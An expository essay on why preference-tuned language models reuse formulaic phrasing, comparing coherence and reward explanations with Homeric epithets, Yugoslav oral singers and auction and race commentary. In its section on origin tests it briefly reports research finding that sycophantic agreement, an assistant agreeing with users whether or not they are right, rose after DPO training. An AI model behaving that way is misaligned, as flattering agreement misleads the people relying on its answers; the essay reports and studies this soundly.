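# Why preference-tuned language models converge on formulaic phrasing for long outputs

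## What preference tuning is and two explanations for repeated phrases

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, much of which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The resulting assistants tend to reuse the same phrases, often in the same order, most noticeably in long answers. Some researchers suspect a parallel with oral poets and other fast speakers, who use ready-made wording to keep composing without losing track of what they are saying. The rival view is that the phrases appear because training rewarded them, and that they may serve no function in the text.

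### How a model writes

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. As Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026), the model adds that token and uses the extended text to predict the next one. The probability of a complete answer, with tokens x₁ to x_T, is the product of all these steps:

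P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. The model's dependence on its own earlier text is called self-conditioning. The procedure never deletes a token, so an unlucky choice affects everything after it.

Any claim about repetition has to account for the sampling settings. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability such as 0.9. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that top-p sampling with a threshold above one half leaves a single candidate whenever one token's probability reaches the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.9, a token with a 90% probability is always chosen.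 Some of the sameness that readers notice may therefore come from the sampler, and a comparison between two models means little unless the researcher controls for the sampling settings.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answered in two sentences.

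Turning one into the other usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. It is still trained to predict the next token, but now on questions paired with good replies.

Preference tuning comes next. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score, the reward. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

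SFT adjusts the model token by token, whereas in RLHF, as Lambert explains, the reward normally covers the whole response. That reward doesn't identify which words raised the score. If the better answers in a batch happen to open with "Certainly!", training reinforces that opening along with the content.

Many training recipes finish with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program scores the answers. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it gets a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. Wording doesn't affect this reward, although some recipes add small rewards for a required format.

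The stages after base training can take little computation relative to how much they change the model. According to Türkoğlu, the base model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, took 3,640 units of computation to train, while SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60. The later stages' share of computation has grown since then, mostly because of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked.

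Leading developers now run many rounds of these methods and publish few details. Two open model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, are more useful to researchers because anyone can download the model from after each stage. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as separate steps.

### Anchor spans, stock phrases and loops

"Repetition" covers at least three things that a model can do, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

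An anchor span is a string that recurs across many separately sampled answers to the same prompt. The term comes from *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to strings of at least 30 characters that appear at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from two models. Asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our". Strictly, the term covers only repetition among a single model's answers, where Jiang and colleagues also observe verbatim overlaps.

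Answers to the same question can be expected to resemble each other somewhat. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that responded to one prompt with different ideas still passed the similarity threshold that Jiang's team had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not account for all of the similarity, but neither team collected comparable answers from people.

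A stock phrase is one that a model uses more often than human writers do, across many different prompts. Lambert lists "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the signs of excessive optimisation in early chat models. The comparison with human writers is essential because, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, raw frequency is not enough. Technical terms need repeating, and an explicit transition can help a reader follow an argument. They use "verbal tic" for an expression only weakly tied to what the passage needs.

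A loop is a failure in which a model repeats the same words over and over within one output. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count an answer as looping when the same 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. In one case, a small model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, was working on a competition problem about pairing letters into words when it began restating that "the word is the pair sorted" and never got out of the loop.

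Evidence about one kind of repetition does not carry over to another. The iPhone wording, for example, is an anchor span but not a stock phrase, because it is no use in an answer about tax. Loops can occur without preference tuning. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave 16,000 sentence openings to small base models from the Pythia family, and 82% of the openings led to repetition under greedy decoding. By contrast, Li and colleagues found no anchor spans in the base-model answers they charted.

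Identical repeated text can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon made a model produce the same repeating cycles in two conditions, once after ordinary prose and once after a prompt that already contained the repeated string twice. The model's confidence differed between the two conditions, and so did the attention heads involved, which are the components that pick up information from earlier tokens. One head pushed strongly towards the repetition after ordinary prose and against it in the other condition.

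### The coherence explanation and the reward explanation

According to the coherence explanation, repeated phrases help a model keep a long output on track. Li and colleagues make this argument for anchor spans, based on the risk of sampling a bad token. If one token in a thousand is a bad choice, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a bad one is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, and for 3,000 tokens it is about 5%. The real chances are probably lower, because the model conditions on its own mistakes, which leads to more of them. A model that steers toward a few familiar passages makes its later output easier to predict, and it can still vary the text between them. Li and colleagues call the result an implicit blueprint and compare it to a bullet-point outline inside the answer. However, the fact that the spans recur does not yet show that the text would be worse without them.

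The reward explanation is that models repeat phrases because training favoured them, whether or not they help. Preference tuning makes a model more likely to produce whatever correlates with a high score. As Lambert stresses, the score is at best a proxy for what users want, and training too hard against a proxy eventually gives users less of what they want. A phrase can become more common because raters like how it sounds, or because it happened to appear in answers that were good for other reasons.

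The two explanations can both be true of the same phrase, because one is about what the phrase does in the text and the other is about how it got there. For example, if raters prefer coherent answers and a standard transition helps make answers coherent, preference tuning will make that transition more common. The transition would then be both an aid to coherence and a product of the reward.

Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Reinforcement learning starts from a base model whose continuations are highly random, and planning is hard when the next state is unpredictable. Reusing passages that scored well before is therefore less risky than exploring new wording. They offer this as a conceptual argument, without an experiment that isolates it.

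Whether the repeated phrases help is still disputed. They could be completely useless under the reward explanation, but not under the coherence explanation.

### Four tests

Four tests help distinguish the two explanations. The reward column below covers only phrases that training favoured and that do nothing for coherence.

| Test | Coherence explanation predicts | Reward explanation predicts | Result that fits both |
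|---|---|---|---|
| Load: does repetition rise when composition gets harder? | More repeated phrasing per thousand words in longer or harder pieces | A rate that depends on where training favoured the phrase, whatever the difficulty | A rise, if training favoured the phrase most on hard prompts |
| Thrift: is there one phrase for each recurring slot? | One phrase per slot, with few rivals | No economy: several interchangeable phrases in one slot, or phrases where nothing calls for them | One dominant phrase, because training can also settle on the top scorer |
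| Removal: does coherence fall when the phrases are suppressed? | A fall, largest in long outputs | No fall, though the reward may drop | A fall, if training rewarded the phrase because it helped |
| Origin: can the phrase be traced to a reward or to training data? | No particular source, but a link to how well the text holds together | A jump at a stage whose reward or data favoured the phrase | A jump at preference tuning, if raters were choosing the more coherent answers |

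The load test is easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues note that a longer answer gives any pattern more chances to appear, so a count per answer will rise with length even if the model's habits stay the same. Repetition can also rise with difficulty because the model is failing. Pipis and colleagues ran OpenThinker-3 1.5B with greedy decoding on the 20 hardest and 20 easiest problems from their set, and it looped on 51% of the hard ones and 13% of the easy ones. They also took the text just before the final loop in the letter-pairing problem and had QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs were used to train the small one, continue it. QwQ-32B made substantial progress without getting stuck, so the repetition there was a breakdown rather than a way of coping with load. A rise in repetition with load supports the coherence explanation only if the text stays good.

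Thrift is the classicist Milman Parry's finding that an oral tradition tends to keep one formula, a ready-made word sequence, for each idea in each metrical slot. Model prose has no metre, so a slot here means a recurring job, such as opening an answer or moving to the next point. How thrifty a model appears depends on which answers are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4%, followed by rarer images. They measured variety as an effective number of options, the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which equals 3 when three options are equally common. This number was 6.23 for the whole pool, which included many answers that gave several metaphors, but only 1.86 for the 617 answers that gave just one. Because a metaphor is short and easy to keep coherent, one option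 can dominate this strongly even where the coherence explanation applies to almost nothing.

Removing a phrase is the closest thing to a direct test of whether it serves a function, provided that the suppression is well targeted. If a model blocked from using one phrase substitutes a paraphrase with the same function, the text will stay coherent and the phrase will wrongly appear useless. Blunt methods can make phrases look more useful than they are, because they also suppress other repetition that the text needs. DRY, a popular sampler add-on against loops, penalises any token that would extend a word-for-word repeat. Chen and Wang found that it lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Mathematical working often has to restate the same expressions, so this loss is little evidence that stock phrases are useful. A different penalty, based on how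 often a continuation had already occurred, maintained the default sampler's accuracy.

The best example of the origin test comes from work on sycophantic agreement, in which an assistant agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked this habit across the training stages of Olmo 3 7B and found that its rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. The study then split the DPO data by source. Training only on pairs ranked by a GPT judge gave a lower rate than training only on pairs from a preset heuristic, which linked the habit to a particular part of the DPO data as well as to the stage. The same method could be used to trace a phrase.

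A base model does not reliably answer questions, so researchers first have to show it worked examples. A phrase or layout that seems to come from the model may therefore have come from the examples. To address this, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) prompted the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B with three examples in two forms, one with the original lists and emphasis and one with that formatting removed.

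## Oral epic singers and the formula

The parallel with oral poets goes back to two American classicists, Milman Parry and Albert Lord, who tried to explain why the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* are so repetitive. Achilles is "swift-footed" even while he sits beside his ships, and the same line announces the dawn 22 times. Parry came to see such phrases as tools for poets who composed aloud and at speed. He and Lord argued in detail that stock wording can help the person who uses it, so their work gives an idea of what good evidence for the coherence explanation would look like.

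### Homer's epithets

Parry was able to use C. E. Schmidt's *Parallel-Homer* (1885), which listed the repeated phrases in the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. Bozzone (2024) points out in *Formularity* that no comparable tool existed for ordinary English until the 1970s. In *Studies in the Epic Technique of Oral Verse-Making* (1930), Parry defined the formula as a group of words that a poet regularly uses "under the same metrical conditions to express a given essential idea". The essential idea is what remains after removing everything that is there for style. For example, the line about early-born, rosy-fingered Dawn reduces to "when it was morning". Parry excluded refrains, echoes and deliberate quotations, such as the witches' greetings in *Macbeth*, because the writer repeats those words for effect rather than to fit an idea into verse.

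Homer's hexameter line has six feet of long and short syllables, and a name fits only in certain places. The poet can fill whatever space is left by adding to the name an epithet that has no bearing on the sentence. The table, from Bozzone's version of one of Parry's charts, lists the phrases for two heroes as grammatical subjects and how often each occurs.

| Space left at the end of the line | Odysseus | Achilles |
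|---|---|---|
| Eight syllables | long-suffering divine Odysseus (38) | divine Achilles who runs to the rescue (21) |
| Seven syllables | Odysseus of many counsels (81); Odysseus conqueror of cities (4) | swift-footed Achilles (31); great-spirited Achilles (1) |
| Five syllables | divine Odysseus (60); good Odysseus (3) | divine Achilles (34); swift Achilles (5) |

Parry measured a system like this by its extension and its thrift. Extension, which he called "length," is the number of different phrases in the system, and it is large if the poet has a phrase for every metrical space. Thrift is the degree to which the system lacks phrases with the same meaning and metrical value, which could replace one another.

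Thrift shows up only when the counts are sorted by slot. Across all 186 namings of Odysseus in the table, the effective number of options (the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors about time) is 3.3, which looks like moderate variety. Within the three slots, it is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. Even these figures overstate the choice, because in Greek "good Odysseus" begins with a vowel and "divine Odysseus" with a consonant, so the two fit after different words.

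It is debatable, though, how finely the slots should be divided. In 1963 the classicist M. W. M. Pope counted "swift Achilles" as a metrical equivalent of "godlike Achilles" (the table's "divine Achilles") and so as a breach of thrift. The two phrases have the same length, but again only one begins with a vowel. Lord accepted the example. In a passage reproduced in Kosmos Society's *Transliteration of Greek for Chapter 5* (2017), he wrote that he was relieved to find Homer less mechanical than people had thought.

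For the longest slot in the table, Parry listed 37 characters, including every important one in the poems, and found only three with a second phrase that could replace the first. Virgil and Apollonius, who wrote epics in Homer's manner, had too many phrases for some purposes and none for others. Parry concluded that no single poet could have built Homer's system and that generations of poets must have done it, each taking up phrases that others had found both pleasing and easy to use, so taste as well as usefulness shaped the selection. He admitted that most of Homer's other phrase systems are smaller than the ones for names and more often contain interchangeable phrases.

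Book 3 of the *Odyssey* provides some direct evidence of the habit. The poet puts "Odysseus' dear son" after a verb that elsewhere precedes names beginning with a consonant, so two vowels meet and disrupt the metre. Bozzone takes such irregularities as a strong sign that the poet was joining ready-made phrases, and relied on the method so heavily that he sometimes let the metre suffer.

But a traditional style need not be oral. Between 1933 and 1935 Parry went to Yugoslavia with Lord, then his student, to record singers who still performed long epics without a text. Parry died in December 1935, aged 33. Lord continued the work and published *The Singer of Tales* in 1960.

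### Composing at ten to twenty lines a minute

In *Singers*, the book's chapter on performance and training, Lord reports that a Yugoslav singer commonly sang ten to twenty lines a minute, or one every three to six seconds. The coffee house audience came and went, and would not put up with many pauses.

The singers had not memorised their songs either, although they said they had. Đemail Zogić told Parry's interviewer that he had learned a song from another singer in one night, and that he could repeat it word for word twenty years later. Lord compared both men's versions and found the same story in different words. He thought Zogić was sincere, because singers who could not read had no clear notion of a word or a line and used "word for word" as an emphatic way of saying "like". Lord's *Introduction* to the book treats every performance as a separate song.

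The singers had a stock of phrases and, more importantly, the patterns behind them. The South Slavic line has ten syllables with a break after the fourth, so an idea may have to fill four syllables, six or all ten. For "in Prilip", a singer could use *u Prilipu*, *u Prilipu gradu* or *u Prilipu gradu bijelome*, the last of which means "in Prilip, that white city". Other town names of the right length, such as *Stambolu* or *Travniku*, fit the same pattern. In the chapter *The Formula*, Lord argues that these patterns matter more than the stock itself. A boy who only collected and rearranged other men's phrases would never become a singer, because he could not remember enough of them to finish a song.

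The singer used formulas to build lines and themes to get through a whole story. Themes are groups of ideas that recur from song to song, such as the gathering of an army. *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (Varshney, 2025) reprints Lord's description of how a singer handles one theme, the assembly. He starts with its head, works down through the nobles to the cupbearer and ends with the hero, so he always knows what to sing next. Varshney also quotes Lord on how themes can make a song less coherent in places. The singer tends to use a theme the way he has used it before, even when the present song needs something else, and this causes the occasional inconsistency for which Homer is famous.

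Lord divides a singer's training into three stages:

1. The boy listens. He picks up the stories, the names, the rhythm and some of the phrases, often before he has decided to sing.
2. He starts to sing, mostly alone or among friends, and has to fit his thoughts to the metre. By meeting the same need again and again he makes the formulas his own. This stage ends when he can sing one song right through for a critical audience.
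3. He adds songs and learns to expand them with ornament, until he can entertain listeners for several nights.

The audience first plays a part in the third stage, where it mainly affects length and ornament, though it could also affect the story. Stjepan Majstorović, a blind beggar from Bihać, had to please his listeners or go unpaid. He sang Serbian songs for Serbs, and for Muslims he sang Muslim songs or changed his own so that the Muslims won the battles.

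### Lord's counts

To measure how formulaic a song was, Lord took fifteen lines from the middle of the "Song of Bagdad", which Salih Ugljanin, an old and accomplished singer, recorded in 1934. He marked every phrase of four, six or ten syllables that appeared more than once in about 12,000 lines from eleven of Ugljanin's songs. He avoided stock scenes such as letter-writing and did not count repeats of the same passage in Ugljanin's two other versions of the song.

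A quarter of the whole lines and half of the half-lines were formulas. The rest followed a known pattern, which Lord defined as having the same rhythm and syntax as other lines and at least one word in the same position. He concluded that "there is nothing in the poem that is not formulaic."

That conclusion rests on the looser category. By the strict count, formulas made up about half of a very small sample. Lord added that this figure would have kept rising if he had checked more than 12,000 lines, and risen further if he had included other singers. Formula density therefore depends on the size of the comparison corpus as well as on the passage, as does any count of a model's repeated phrases.

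Lord also tested thrift, which people cite less often. He searched about 9,000 lines of Ugljanin's songs for the idea "he mounted his horse" and checked whether the singer ever had two ways of saying it under the same conditions. He found one clear breach, the verb forms *posede* and *zasede*, which differ only in their prefix. But he reached that result by counting sound as one of the conditions. *Pojaše đogata* and *zasede đogata* have the same meaning and meter, yet Lord denied that they were equivalents because the vowels of one echoed the words before it. He may be right about the singer's ear, but any phrase becomes thrifty if the analyst defines the conditions narrowly enough, so the analyst has to fix them before counting.

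The other result is more useful for the study of models. Lord found thrift in individual singers but not across districts or whole traditions, where different singers had settled on different phrases. He used this to explain why Maurice Bowra, another classicist, had seen no thrift in oral poetry outside Homer, since it would not be visible in a collection of songs by many singers.

### Benson and Finnegan

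Lord believed that the density of formulas in a text was perhaps the most reliable way to tell whether it was oral. Others applied the idea to medieval poetry, and in 1953 Francis Magoun argued from the formulas in *Beowulf* that the poem had oral origins.

Larry Benson's 1966 reply is the main objection to the whole method. He looked at Old English poems translated from Latin. More than half of *The Phoenix*, for example, follows a Latin poem. These poets worked from books, and their verse was highly formulaic too, so a high density of formulas alone cannot prove oral composition.

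The anthropologist Ruth Finnegan broadened this criticism in *Oral Poetry* (1977), objecting to the use of South Slavic singers as the model for all oral poetry. Somali poets, for instance, often compose a poem before performing it rather than during the performance, and reciters then try to keep its wording. She also doubted that scholars had agreed on what a formula is, or on how many a text must contain to count as oral.

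In *Homer as an Oral-Traditional Poet*, Lord complained that critics attacked single formulas and ignored the systems those formulas belonged to, which had been the core of Parry's case. He also pointed to later scholars who had refined the theory. Parry had already compared Homer with written verse in 1930. He estimated that Euripides repeated himself or borrowed from the other tragedians in about one iambic line in forty, compared with more than one line in two for Homer. Lord agreed with those who put performance above words that a text can mislead a reader who does not know its context, but he rejected the idea that the words don't matter.

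A high density of formulas still doesn't prove that a poem was composed orally. The translators Benson studied had time to choose their words and used the traditional phrases anyway, presumably because that was how poetry in their language sounded. This leaves open whether formulas help a singer who has three seconds to find a line, but it does mean that a phrase can begin as an aid to fast composition and then pass to people who don't need the aid. Much the same could happen with a language model, which learns from many texts whose authors had their own reasons for repeating themselves.

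### What Homerists count now

Scholars still have not agreed on a definition of the formula. Parry's definition combines a feature of the text, a repeated expression in a fixed metrical position, with something in the poet's mind, the essential idea. Later scholars tended to favour one or the other, and those who wanted to count formulas relied on repetition. Bryan Hainsworth showed in 1968 that poets also move, stretch, split and inflect their phrases. Joseph Russo extended the term to patterns of metre and parts of speech that share no words. Gregory Nagy considers everything in the tradition formulaic, which leaves no distinction between formulaic and other phrasing to measure.

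Bozzone sorts phrases by how much they share rather than giving a single definition of the formula. Some share only an association of ideas, such as pain and suffering. Words that repeatedly appear near each other form a collocation. A collocation with a fixed syntax is a construction, and a construction with a fixed place in the line is a metrical construction, which is close to what Parry meant by a formula.

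One study of the *Iliad* and *Odyssey* put Homer's formularity at about 50%, far below the 90% that Parry and Lord had suggested from short samples. Ready-made phrases make up about the same share of ordinary English. Homer stands out for the length of his repeated sequences. Bozzone counted every word sequence that recurs in a text, whether or not it makes sense as a phrase. Among recurring five-word sequences, those used more than twice account for 25% of the occurrences in Homer and 10% in Herodotus's *Histories*, a prose work of nearly the same size. Quintus of Smyrna, who imitated Homer's style in writing, has fewer repeated sequences than Homer at every length when the comparison accounts for his poem's smaller size.

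Bozzone reads the long sequences as signs of mastery, much as an expert chess player sees a position as a few large groups of pieces. The singer retrieves a long unit from memory and can give his attention to the story. Bozzone does not claim that the sequences prove oral composition. When one text is more formulaic than another, she notes, its author may have been under more strain, more practised, or less interested in originality, or the analyst may know that kind of text better.

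### Singers and language models

Varshney goes through *The Singer of Tales* passage by passage and finds a counterpart in language models for each part of Lord's account. The first stage of a singer's training corresponds to collecting and selecting data, and the second to pre-training, which produces the base model. The third corresponds to fine-tuning and alignment, including preference tuning, with the audience providing the feedback. Varshney describes formulas as quick solutions to the problem of preserving the meaning, staying fluent and fitting the metre all at once. A model faces constraints of style and harmlessness instead.

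The comparison works best for composition in one pass. A singer cannot take back a line, and a model normally cannot delete a token, so both have to continue from what they have just produced. Both also learn fixed strings and patterns they can vary. Varshney limits the claim to a single pass and says that methods that choose among several outputs, or revise them, bring a model closer to a writer.

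The match with preference tuning is weaker because, in Lord's account, the singer learns his formulas in the second stage, to keep to the metre, before his audience has much influence. In the third stage, his listeners influence how long and ornate his songs become. If preference tuning worked like this third stage, a base model would already have the fixed phrases, and tuning would mostly change length and elaboration. Varshney's comparison of ornament with helpfulness is plausible, but anchor spans were missing from Li and colleagues' base-model answers and seem to appear only with later training. Majstorović's altered battles are a closer parallel to preference tuning than the formulas are, since he changed his songs for the people who paid him.

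Varshney also treats the repetition that greedy decoding produces as the kind seen in Homer, but the two have different causes. Homer repeats his phrase for Odysseus when Odysseus reappears in the story, while a decoding loop repeats words that nothing in the text calls for again.

Singers and models also work under different pressures. A singer has a few seconds per line and an audience waiting, so retrieving a whole phrase saves him effort. Under ordinary decoding, a model takes one step per token whether the phrase is stock or new, so choosing a familiar one saves no time. Parry stressed that an oral poet cannot reread what he has just composed, whereas a model has its earlier text available word for word, up to its context limit. So if repeated phrases help a model, they are unlikely to do so by saving time or sparing its memory. A better candidate is Li and colleagues' proposal that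 familiar passages make the rest of the output easier to predict.

William Benzon raised a different doubt in *GPT-3, the phrasal lexicon, Parry/Lord, and the Homeric epics* (2022). He accepted that formulas resemble what Joseph Becker called the phrasal lexicon in 1975, a large store of ready-made phrases that speakers stitch together. But he argued that a story consists of characters acting on one another, which the words only convey. In oral tradition, the words change between performances while the characters and their actions stay the same. GPT-3 had trained only on words, and Benzon suspected that it had learned next to nothing about plot. He doubted that longer context would be enough to produce coherent stories even a tenth as long as Homer's epics.

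The part about length is out of date, since GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once and current models can take in hundreds of times as many. By March 2026 Benzon himself was discussing language models as a possible model for oral narrative. His distinction between wording and story still matters because it shows a mismatch in the coherence explanation. In Lord's account, themes are mainly what hold a long song together, while formulas help the singer finish the line. Li and colleagues compare anchor spans to an outline running through the answer, which makes them more like themes. The success of formulas in epic verse therefore only indirectly supports the idea that repeated strings keep a long answer coherent. A closer test would check whether a model's answers keep a fixed order of topics when the wording changes.

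### What the singers add to the four tests

When a collector asked a singer to dictate a song, the singer had more time to compose. Lord, in passages that Varshney reprints, says that the extra time did not free a singer to compose in a new way and was more of a hindrance, although a gifted singer could use it to make a longer and richer song. A habit formed under time pressure can therefore persist after the pressure eases. Similarly, if a model repeats phrases just as often when the task gets easier, those phrases may still have been useful when the model acquired them.

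Nobody can delete a formula from a singer's memory, but a new idea sometimes left a singer without a phrase that fitted. Lord describes how Ugljanin put telegrams into a song about a recent war. The plural fitted easily into a line made for an older kind of official document. The singular, *teligraf*, has three syllables, and his formulas for messages had room for two or four. One of his lines came out a syllable too long, but by the last time the word appears in the song he had found a pattern that fitted. The error is good evidence that the formulas helped him control line length, since that is where he slipped when he lacked one. Researchers who remove a phrase from a model's output should likewise state beforehand what the phrase is meant to do, and measure that along with overall quality. They should also allow for the model finding a substitute, as Ugljanin soon did.

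Lord thought it impossible to discover who had first made any particular formula, because each singer had learned it from others who had learned it in turn. Researchers are better placed to trace the origin of formulaic phrasing in open models such as Olmo 3, whose training stages they can compare.

Thrift is the most valuable of the four here, although Parry did not contrast it with frequency. He called the number of times a phrase appears "the direct measure of its usefulness", and he argued that repetition implies thrift, since a poet who uses one phrase 72 times passes up every other way of saying the same thing. That reasoning works for Homer because the idea and its position in the line are fixed. Fifty uses of a phrase for Athena show thrift if the poet needed to name her in that position fifty times, but not if he needed to five hundred times. The usual counts of stock phrases in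 model text, given per thousand words, leave out how often the occasion arose, so they show that a model favors a phrase but not whether the phrase serves a purpose.

Varshney and Benzon do not test model output for thrift. Such a test would have to define the slots in advance and count every phrase that fills each one. It should treat each model separately, as Lord treated each singer. Low variety within a slot fits both explanations, but extension, the range of slots the phrases cover, would help to separate them. Homer has different phrases for different metrical spaces, with little duplication. If a model's phrases were tools, they should be spread across the jobs in a long answer in the same way. Phrases that training merely favoured could cluster in a few jobs and be absent from others, as happens in Virgil.

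## Auctioneers, sports commentators and everyday fluent speech

The singers' formulas had to fit a metre, but model prose has none. Everyday speech is a closer comparison, since it has no metre either and is still full of ready-made wording. In 1983 the linguists Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder posed two puzzles about native speakers: how they find the few natural-sounding ways of saying something among all the grammatical ones, and how they talk so fluently when they can plan so little at a time.

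The linguist Koenraad Kuiper notes in *On the Linguistic Properties of Formulaic Speech* (2000) that an auctioneer making the last call for bids will ask "Any more bids?" but not "Has anyone a further bid?", which is just as grammatical. Speakers learn which version their community uses. Convention can therefore leave only one phrase in use for a slot even when nobody is in a hurry, so thrift (having one phrase per slot) is weaker evidence of a formula's usefulness in prose than in Homer.

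Pawley and Syder argued that native speakers can process no more than a single clause of eight to ten words at once when the wording is new. Yet people say "You can lead a horse to water, but you can't make him drink" without hesitating. Conklin and Schmitt (2012) explain in *The Processing of Formulaic Language* that, according to Pawley and Syder, speakers recall such phrases from long-term memory, which has plenty of room. This spares working memory, the small store for whatever a person is using at that moment. The proverb is a weak example, because it has two clauses and neither is longer than seven words. Pawley and Syder claimed more broadly that speakers know a great many whole sentences and half-filled sentence frames, which they can chain together with little planning.

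### Fast and slow commentary

Kuiper wanted to see how other demands on a speaker affect speech, so he looked for settings where those demands varied while the speaking task stayed much the same. He chose auctions and sports commentary. He attended as a spectator until he understood what the speakers were doing besides talking, then recorded and transcribed them. A race caller has to recognise the horses, remember their names and follow an order that keeps changing. A cricket commentator has long periods in which little happens. A house auctioneer has ample time, while a wool or tobacco auctioneer sells one lot about every five seconds. The table sets out what Kuiper reports in *Talking in Real Time*.

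| Pressure on the speaker | Examples | Wording | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cricket, baseball, house auctions | Formulas mixed with new sentences | Often lively, with normal hesitation |
| High | Horse racing, ice hockey, fairly fast auctions | Mostly formulas | Close to a monotone, with few or no pauses |
| Extreme | Wool and tobacco auctions | Almost nothing but numbers | Single words in place of phrases |

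Speakers use more stock phrases as pressure rises, but far fewer once it becomes too great. Kuiper attributes this drop among wool and tobacco auctioneers to their having too little capacity left even to retrieve a phrase. So a model's using fewer stock phrases on the hardest tasks would not, by itself, be evidence against the coherence explanation.

The pressure on race callers comes from having to watch and remember while they talk, not from talking fast. Conversation runs at about five to six syllables a second, and Kuiper found that formulaic performers usually average about the same. Race callers, he writes in *The Evolution of an Oral Tradition* (1991), "do not speak rapidly, just very fluently." They keep an even rate and almost never pause or restart a sentence.

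### How a race call works

The callers Kuiper studied in Canterbury, New Zealand, all follow the same plan. They name the horses in running order, then start again from the leader, and they repeat this cycle until a last one after the finish. At any point they may also say where the field is on the track or how far it has to run. Each formula belongs to one place in this plan. "First out was" occurs only in the opening cycle, and one caller uses "round the Showgrounds bend they come" to get from the last horse back to the first. Auctioneers follow a similar plan. They describe the lot, look for an opening bid, call the bids, make the sale and sometimes add an epilogue.

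Kuiper found that these plans are shallow, with at most four or five levels of structure and never an auction inside an auction. He argues that performers repeat sections rather than nest them because nesting would require them to remember their place in the outer section while performing the inner one.

The formulas allow some variation. An auctioneer selling a house can call a bid as "I have X dollars", "X dollars" or simply "X". Kuiper describes a formula as a small network of paths, with few options at each step. A speaker picks a formula that suits the current point in the plan, then a path through it. Someone building a sentence from scratch isn't limited to so few options.

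Race callers know hundreds of formulas, and several may suit the same point. Kuiper says the choice among them makes no functional difference, but speakers need variety to stay interesting. These performers therefore violate thrift, as Parry defined it, even though they use formulas under heavy load. So if a model has several interchangeable phrases for the same purpose, that is only weak evidence that the phrases don't help coherence.

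The most ingenious formulas give the caller time. "And going up with them is" puts the horse's name last, so the caller can identify the horse while speaking. This takes more complicated grammar than putting the horse first. Kuiper had considered the hypothesis that pressure would keep the grammar simple, but the recordings contradicted its strongest form. Callers retrieve the phrases from memory, so a complicated one need not be harder to produce.

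Callers also repeat themselves, as in "Gold Bar still out in front by twelve lengths. Gold Bar by twelve lengths." This saves effort because the caller doesn't have to pick out another horse. In the early recordings, most repeats were about a leading contender. In the later ones, all of them were about the leader or the horse about to take the lead, so repetition had also become a way to highlight the front of the race.

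### What else differs between a race and a cricket match

The contrast between racing and cricket commentary is the closest this research comes to a natural experiment on load, but the comparison is loose. In *Talking in Real Time*, Kuiper describes the difference without giving counts, and cricket commentary also has plenty of formulas. The NZ Herald reported his finding that commentators in all the sports he studied keep to a fairly rigid formula and often take decades to reach their peak.

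Horse races and cricket matches differ in their events as well as in the load on the commentator, so load may not be the only reason race commentary is more formulaic. Every race has a start, an order and a finish, so the same phrases fit every time, while a lull in a cricket match leaves the commentator free to talk about anything. Ice hockey is partial evidence against this objection, because its commentary is formulaic even though open play is too irregular for a fixed plan. But hockey also consists of a few kinds of event, such as passes, that recur constantly.

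Practice is another confound, as the history of race-calling shows. New Zealand's first race broadcast was in 1926, and the earliest surviving recordings date from 1935. In those, Frank Jarrett already structured his calls as modern callers do and used many of the same formulas, but he paused often and spoke with fairly normal intonation. By 1954 his successor, Dave Clarkson, was chanting and hardly ever hesitated. Reon Murtha's 1987 call has no hesitations at all. A race made much the same demands on all three men, so load cannot explain why they sounded so different. Jarrett's pauses also show that a stock of formulas does not guarantee fluency. Kuiper cautions that few early recordings survive and that those recordings begin late in the race.

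Comparing commentary within one sport removes some of these problems. Kuiper and Leaper (2022) describe how one rugby commentator narrates the live action, and when play stops, the commentators take turns discussing it, often prompted by replays. The people and the match stay the same while the pressure drops, but the job also changes from narrating to assessing.

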